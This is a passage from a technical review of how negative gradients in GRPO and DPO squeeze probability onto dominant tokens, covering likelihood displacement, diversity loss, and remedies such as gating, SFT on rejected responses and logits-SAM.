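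In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how GRPO changes the probability of correct answers. They sampled eight answers to each maths question and kept only the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each of these questions, they made one GRPO update, recorded the change in the correct answers' log-probabilities, and reset the model.

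Some correct answers gained almost no probability, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, many lost probability. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the downward pushes, the correct answers usually gained much more. On-policy sampling therefore does not guarantee that correct answers become more likely, even after a single update on fresh samples.

The main cause here is probably that wrong answers resemble correct ones. Deng and colleagues found that the affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One example question is how many of the primes below 30 are odd. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly but drops 29 at the end and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalizes all of its tokens equally, including words such as "prime" and "odd" that the correct answer also needs.

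The researchers tested this explanation by ranking 57 questions by a score that combines the similarity of the hidden vectors with the similarity of the prediction errors. The ten highest-scoring questions included five of the ten whose correct answers gained the least likelihood or lost the most. With a random ranking, the top ten would include fewer than two of them on average.

Squeezing may still contribute. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools such as search engines. According to its theorem, wrong answers do more harm to correct ones when they closely resemble the correct answers or have a low probability under the model. Low probability also makes squeezing worse in off-policy DPO.

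Removing the downward pushes did not improve accuracy overall, even though it led to larger gains in the likelihood of correct answers. Deng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with and without the downward pushes and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. Full GRPO scored 41.1%, and the version with only upward pushes scored 39.8%. About half of that difference comes from a single problem on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 questions, so the result is only weak evidence that the downward pushes helped.

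They then weakened the penalty only on the tokens that most harmed correct answers. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points across five training setups. The largest gain, for a 3-billion-parameter model, came mainly from solving five more problems on a 40-question competition, while accuracy fell on two larger benchmarks.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of answers?

If squeezing builds up during reinforcement learning, a model should settle on a few ways of answering. Researchers often test for this with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and Pass@k with a large $k$ measures how many problems the model can still solve by trying different approaches.

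Huo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions. Pass@128 on AIME 2025 didn't rise steadily in any of the runs, and they attribute this to squeezing. The evidence is indirect, because a model can fail to find new solutions for many reasons besides a loss of unlikely tokens. AIME 2025 also has only 30 questions, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

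The SPS method alternates GRPO with phases that train the model to imitate some of its own earlier answers, favoring unlikely ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised Pass@128 on the BRUMO competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. Raising the probability of unlikely answers should counteract a narrowing distribution whatever caused it, so the gain doesn't show that squeezing was the cause.

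Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which raising one correct answer lowers the alternatives, and penalizing an error then shifts probability to tokens that are already dominant. The model samples the alternatives less and less often, so they get fewer chances to recover. The table shows the average share of problems solved at least once in their tests, with 256 attempts per problem on three small benchmarks and 16 on two larger ones.

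| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9% | 70.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 77.0% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55.1% | 43.8% | 47.1% |

The Llama model lost much of its range, but the two Qwen models barely changed. If the loop is a general property of GRPO, it must be very weak in some models or take longer to develop than these runs lasted.

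Wang and colleagues also claim that squeezing is mathematically certain to eliminate about 16% of valid reasoning paths. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B's top-ranked token with the next token of a reference solution and found that the two differed at 16% of positions. But a different token may only be a different wording or the start of another correct solution, so the 16% figure is weak evidence of how many problems would become unsolvable.

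Whenever training penalizes a token, their method, anchored policy optimization, also raises the total probability of the reference model's eight most likely tokens, excluding the penalized one. They expect this to revive valid alternatives that earlier training had suppressed.

The gradient only partly does this, because it also raises logits in proportion to current probabilities. In the five-token example, let B be the error and A, C and D the tokens to protect. A small step using only the added force raises the probability of A but lowers the probabilities of C and D. The combined probability of the three still rises, because A gains more than C and D together lose.

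The method raised the average Pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.7% under GRPO to 50.7%. But a weaker version of the added force preserved slightly more solvable problems than the default strength did. If the force worked mainly by restoring probability to rare alternatives, a stronger one should have preserved more, at least up to a point.

### Why did penalties alone preserve diversity?

The strongest evidence against squeezing as the main cause of lost diversity comes from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems, sampling eight answers to each. They trained one version only on the correct answers, to make those more likely, and another only on the incorrect answers, to make those less likely.

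| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Training on incorrect answers alone made the model nearly as accurate as GRPO did and preserved the variety of its answers. Its entropy on test questions stayed close to the starting model's, while training on correct answers alone reduced entropy quickly and GRPO's results were in between. The AIME differences at 256 attempts amount to only one to three problems, but the MATH results and the entropy curves are consistent with them.

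If squeezing were the main cause of narrowing, training with only downward pushes should have caused the most narrowing. In this experiment, upward pushes caused more of it. This result also weakens Huo and colleagues' argument, because they inferred squeezing from GRPO runs that contained both upward and downward pushes.

The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions. Wang and colleagues tested the incorrect-only method on the same model with different training data. Their measure of solvable problems was 77.0% before training, 77.4% after incorrect-only training and 76.6% after GRPO. They didn't test the method on the Llama model, which lost most of its range under GRPO, so penalties alone might still narrow that model's answers.

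The two sides disagree partly because they describe the same update differently. Zhu and colleagues point out that penalizing a token raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which they see as respecting what the model already knows. Ren and Sutherland start from the same rule, but Zhu and colleagues' description omits the tokens that lose probability even though their logits rise.

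The gradient analysis by Zhu and colleagues also uses the gentler penalty on $p_y$, even for PPO and GRPO. This is correct only as an average over all the samples the model might have drawn, because an unlikely token that does get sampled is still pushed down at full strength.

Maximizing the total probability of correct answers is equivalent to minimizing the total probability of incorrect ones, because the two totals add up to one. The two training objectives differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient. With unlimited samples and very small steps of plain gradient descent, they would produce the same model. The large differences in diversity must therefore come from practical details such as the small number of samples, the optimizer, or repeated updates on one batch.

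A likely reason is chance in which answers the model samples. Suppose a question has two correct answers, each with a probability of 0.5, and the model samples one of them. An upward push with $\varepsilon = 1$ raises that answer's probability to 0.73, so the model is more likely to sample it again. The average over many runs stays at 0.5, but any single run tends to drift towards one answer. Training only on incorrect answers makes no update here, because both answers are correct.

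When every answer to a question is wrong, only the incorrect-only version makes random updates. But the starting model already got 63% of MATH test answers right, and training raised that share, so the correct-only version would have made more random updates as training went on. GRPO makes no update when the answers are all right or all wrong, because every reward then equals the group average. Repeating the correct-only run without the questions the model always gets right would test this explanation.

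Zhu and colleagues also kept both kinds of push but cut the upward ones to a tenth of their strength. This version scored 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and 96.7% with 256, combining GRPO's accuracy with almost all of the original model's range. With unlimited samples, changing the weight of the upward pushes would only rescale the update, so this benefit must also depend on how training works in practice.

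Downward pushes do not always preserve diversity. Ren and Sutherland cite a machine translation study by Choshen et al. (2020), which compared rewards between 0 and 1 with the same rewards shifted to between −0.5 and 0.5. The shift introduced downward pushes, and the model's predictions became more peaked. On average, the shift should have no effect, so the difference again depends on the particular samples and updates. A translation model has a huge number of possible outputs, and many of its poor samples may contain unlikely words, whereas a maths model often makes the same likely mistake. Recording $p_y$ and $S$ for every penalized token in both settings would show whether this difference in samples accounts for the opposite results.

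## Can squeezing be reduced when the data are fixed?

Sampling fresh responses takes computing time and a way to judge each one, so many developers work with a fixed set of preference pairs. They can still try to reduce squeezing by making the rejected responses more likely before DPO starts, or by changing how training lowers their probability. Both approaches have improved results in tests, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reduced squeezing.

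### Raising the rejected responses first

Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before running DPO as usual. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so DPO no longer starts by pushing down responses the model already finds unlikely. It may also make other good answers more likely, since many rejected responses are themselves reasonable.

In the earlier five-token distribution (A 0.60, B 0.25, C 0.10, D 0.049, E 0.001), a small push against E lowers C's log-probability by 0.33 per unit of step size. Suppose SFT first raises E to 0.30 and shrinks the other four in proportion. The same push then raises C's log-probability by 0.07 per unit, and A, B and D gain too. But C starts to lose probability again once E has fallen to about 0.25.

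DPO's weight on each pair limits the later damage because it depends on how far the responses have moved since SFT. Suppose a rejected response has a log-probability of −130 after ordinary SFT and −90 after SFT on both chosen and rejected responses. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen response's log-probability stays the same, the weight drops to a tenth of its starting value once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by about 29. The rejected response is then at −159 after ordinary SFT and −119 after SFT on both, which is still higher than the −130 at which ordinary DPO began.

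Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. They trained two versions with SFT for two epochs, one on the chosen responses and the other on both the chosen and rejected responses, then ran the same DPO on each. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two versions' answers to 1,000 test prompts. The table shows how often they preferred the version whose SFT included the rejected responses.

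| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

With about 1,000 comparisons, chance alone can move a win rate by roughly 3 points in either direction. The 52% win rate with Claude as judge is therefore no clear advantage, but the 65% with GPT-3.5 Turbo judging the same two models is a large one. After four epochs, the new pipeline had a clearly higher win rate with both judges.

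The new version was slightly worse than the ordinary one before DPO, as one would expect after training on worse answers, but better afterward, so its advantage must have developed during DPO. Ren and Sutherland note that it also had more room to improve. That could explain a larger gain, but not why it overtook the ordinary version.

The probability curves support the same conclusion. During DPO, the chosen, rejected and other tracked responses all lost probability more slowly in the new pipeline than in the ordinary one. The sum for the top-ranked tokens was higher than in the ordinary pipeline after SFT, but it dropped when DPO began and ended lower. On UltraFeedback, it rose more slowly than in the ordinary pipeline, without the initial drop.

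These results make it likely that the new pipeline weakens squeezing, and they show that one small model gave better answers with it. They don't establish that weaker squeezing caused the better answers, because SFT on both kinds of response also doubles the number of examples per epoch and changes the reference model for DPO. A fairer control would add the same number of other responses to the same prompts, using ones that DPO would not later push down. The judges also never saw the degenerate answers, so the win rates don't include any benefit from having fewer of them.

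Mouiche and Bahi repeated the method on Pythia-410M and found little benefit for the chosen responses, whose log-probability fell by 12.2 during DPO, compared with 11.9 in the ordinary pipeline. The log-probability of unrelated and scrambled text fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6, but the gap between chosen and rejected responses also grew less. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that a better starting point is not enough, but a single comparison on one small model can't settle the question.

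### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Another option is to leave SFT alone and weaken the downward push whenever the rejected response is already unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi's gate does this. It turns $s$, either the geometric mean or the tenth percentile of the rejected response's token probabilities, into a factor $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r^+ - g\,r^-\,]\big)$$

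Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities since the reference model. Training treats the gate $g$ as a constant, so it can't lower the loss by changing the gate. In the version where $s$ is the geometric mean, $\tau$ is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 50. A rejected response with a geometric mean of 0.20 keeps 99% of its weight, one at 0.10 keeps half, and one at 0.05 keeps 8%.

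The gate sits inside the sigmoid, so it also affects the upward push. It shrinks the measured gap, which keeps the loss from flattening out. The table compares the pushes for a model whose chosen response has lost 5 units and whose rejected response has lost 30, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Upward push on chosen | Downward push on rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | $0.08\beta$ | $0.08\beta$ |
| Gate at 0.1 | $0.55\beta$ | $0.055\beta$ |
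| Gate at 0.44 | $0.31\beta$ | $0.13\beta$ |

With the gate at 0.1, the downward push is only about a quarter weaker than in ordinary DPO, while the upward push is seven times stronger. At 0.44, roughly the lowest value the percentile version of the gate can reach, both pushes are stronger than in ordinary DPO. A gated run may never reach this state, since the gate weakens the downward push early in training. But a rise in the chosen response's probability is still poor evidence of less squeezing, because the stronger upward push alone could cause it.

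Unrelated and scrambled text is a better indicator. The table gives changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. Cal-DPO adds a term to DPO that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

| Method | Growth of the gap | Chosen | Unrelated and scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
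| Gate, geometric mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate, tenth percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

The gap between preferred and rejected responses grew less in the gated models than under ordinary DPO, so part of the difference may come from less preference learning. IPO is the more useful comparison because its gap grew exactly as much as it did with the geometric-mean gate. Unrelated and scrambled text still fell more than five times as far under IPO, so the gate did more than limit the gap. Cal-DPO came close to the gated results without checking how unlikely a rejected response is. Mouiche and Bahi also report that gating slowed the rise of the top-ranked tokens.

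The chosen response gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, with the same gate settings throughout. This is fairly strong evidence that gating prevents likelihood displacement. The comparison of rejected responses is less convincing, because it treats a smaller fall in probability as an improvement. With LLaMA-7B, the gated version rated best slightly raised the rejected response's probability, although DPO is supposed to lower it.

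The gated models won all 32 comparisons judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. The comparisons all used the same 30 prompts, so they are far from independent, and the smaller advantages could easily be due to chance.

### A similar gate for image captions

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* had already introduced a similar gate a year earlier. Its "cooling weight" uses the average token log-probability $\bar\ell$ of the rejected caption, which is the log of the geometric mean:

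$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

The weight multiplies $r^-$ in the DPO loss, just as $g$ does. With a floor of −3 and $\tau = 1$, for example, the weight is 0.5 for a rejected caption at −3, 0.12 at −5, and less than 0.01 at −8. Unlike Mouiche and Bahi's gate, this weight can approach zero. Like the gate, it has the side effect of strengthening the upward push on the chosen caption.

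Before this stage, the researchers run a modified form of SFT that includes the rejected captions. They describe it as making sure that the model still gives these captions enough probability, which would resemble Ren and Sutherland's remedy. But the printed loss does the opposite. Its extra term is

$$\lambda \cdot \max\big(0,\; C + \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

This is positive only when the rejected caption's log-probability is above $-C$, so it pushes likely captions down and never raises unlikely ones. Either version could keep predictions from becoming too peaked. Pushing down a likely token can spread probability to its alternatives. The higher entropy the researchers measured after this stage therefore doesn't show which version they ran.

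The full method outscored both SFT and ordinary DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Averaged over five runs, its CIDEr score for COCO captions was 142.6, compared with 136.5 for SFT and 136.9 for DPO. On MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, it scored 74.6%, compared with 71.8% for SFT and 71.1% for DPO.

The researchers credit most of the gain to the cooling weight. But most of the rejected captions came from the model itself during training, and only some came from a fixed dataset, so the results don't show how well the cooling weight works on fixed data alone.

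### Correcting the logit update

Both gates reduce the push on the rejected response as a whole. Luo and colleagues instead try to change where the probability goes, using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an established method from supervised learning. SAM temporarily moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters.

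Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the computation because it needs two full passes through the network. Luo and colleagues' version, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer's weights, so it can reuse the hidden vectors from the first pass. It added 2–3% to the training time of Pythia-2.8B.

With fixed features, their formula for a small downward push on token $y$ becomes

$$\Delta z \approx \varepsilon\,(q - \tilde\rho\, H q), \qquad q = p - e_y, \qquad H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

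The first term is the usual push, and the second is SAM's correction, where $H$ is the curvature of the softmax loss, $h$ is a hidden vector, and $\tilde\rho = \rho\,\lVert h\rVert / \lVert q\rVert$.

In the five-token example, the correction mainly reduces A's gain. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\tilde\rho = 1$, A's logit rises by 0.50 instead of 0.60, B's by 0.30 instead of 0.25, and C's by 0.13 instead of 0.10. A's probability ends at 0.66 instead of 0.69, so there is less squeezing, while the logit of the target, E, falls by almost exactly as much as before. Luo and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the most likely untargeted token gains less than under ordinary gradient descent. If the correction has the wrong sign, squeezing gets worse.

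The correction may be very small in practice, though. The best value of $\rho$ in their tests was $10^{-4}$, and moving the output layer by that distance changes the logits at any position by at most $10^{-4}$ times the length of the hidden vector. If that length were 100, A's logit in the example would rise by 0.599 instead of 0.600. Unless hidden vectors are far longer than 100, the formula can't easily explain a large benefit.

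The measured benefits vary. In the table, GPT-5-mini was the judge for the Pythia runs. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 are benchmarks of open-ended instructions.

| Model and measure | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, wins over SFT model | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, wins over chosen responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, wins over SFT model | 84.2% | 89.6% |
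| Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, wins over chosen responses | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-2B-IT, refusals on test prompts | 70.8% | 75.4% |

For Pythia-2.8B, only $\rho = 10^{-4}$ beat ordinary DPO on all four measures, while $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$ each lowered at least one. If Luo and colleagues picked $\rho$ by these same win rates, the table overstates the gain. The refusal rates are consistent with a test set of 65 prompts. If that is the size, the improvement for Gemma amounts to three more refusals.

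One of their measurements is hard to reconcile with less squeezing. They report that Mistral-7B ended with lower total curvature in logit space, 259 instead of 273, and take this as a sign of a better solution. But the trace of $H$ at one position equals $1 - S$, where $S$ is the sum of squared probabilities, so a lower trace would mean more peaked predictions. This objection doesn't apply if they measured the curvature of the full DPO loss, for which the identity doesn't hold.

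### Why not drop the negative gradient?

Developers could avoid pushing responses down by training on the chosen responses alone, but that would amount to more SFT, which raises the probability of similar but worse answers along with the chosen ones. Ordinary DPO improves on SFT despite squeezing. In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, the model after four epochs of ordinary DPO beat the SFT model in 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 64% of those judged by Claude. The DPO model had also trained for longer, so the negative gradient may not account for all of the improvement.

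Ren and Sutherland distinguish between benign and harmful negative gradients. A strong push in a low-probability region is harmful, but they regard a "well-regulated" one as useful and common. They add that developers often limit the harm unintentionally, for example by using a smaller learning rate for DPO than for SFT. On-policy sampling also helps. Comparing $p_y$ with $S$ makes their distinction more precise, because a small push against a token with $p_y \ge S$ raises the probability of every other token.

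Their example of a benign use is machine unlearning. Memorized text is likely at first, so pushing it down does little harm early on, but further pushes become harmful as the model forgets. Negative preference optimization, an unlearning method by Ruiqi Zhang et al. (2024), therefore weakens the push as the text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push has about a tenth of its initial weight once the text's log-probability has fallen by 30.

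In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback but left out the negative gradient, the downward push on rejected responses, for the first 3,000 steps. Win rates were lower than with ordinary DPO over the same period. In another run, they continued from step 6,000 of ordinary DPO without the upward push on preferred responses, and performance also fell. Both pushes therefore seem useful, though perhaps at different times.

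They chose these periods by calculating, at each checkpoint, whether a small step using only one of the pushes would make the model's final answers more likely. Early in training, the upward push made those answers more likely and the downward push made them less likely. The downward push began to make them more likely around step 3,500, and the upward push made them less likely after about step 5,500.

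Wang and colleagues suggest that squeezing explains the late change, because pushing down rejected responses amplifies other likely ones. This is plausible because they generated the final answers by always taking the most likely token, which squeezing favours. The pattern held in Qwen3-1.7B when they instead sampled the final answers at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, but these temperatures still favour likely tokens. A push that makes the final answers more likely does not necessarily improve them.

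They also tried a schedule that starts with only the upward push, at double strength, and gradually replaces it with the downward push. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, ordinary DPO beat the SFT model 72.1% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B and 67.1% for Llama3-8B. Versions of the schedule beat the SFT model 83.6–87.9% of the time for Qwen and 69.5–77.5% for Llama. These win rates aren't adjusted for answer length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain.

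This result qualifies the earlier ablation. The schedule selected for Pythia-2.8B used no downward push for the first 2,500 steps, so leaving it out early may slow progress without harming the final model. The later phase looks riskier, because in two of the three schedules plotted for this model, performance dropped noticeably once the downward push dominated, which is also when squeezing should be strongest.
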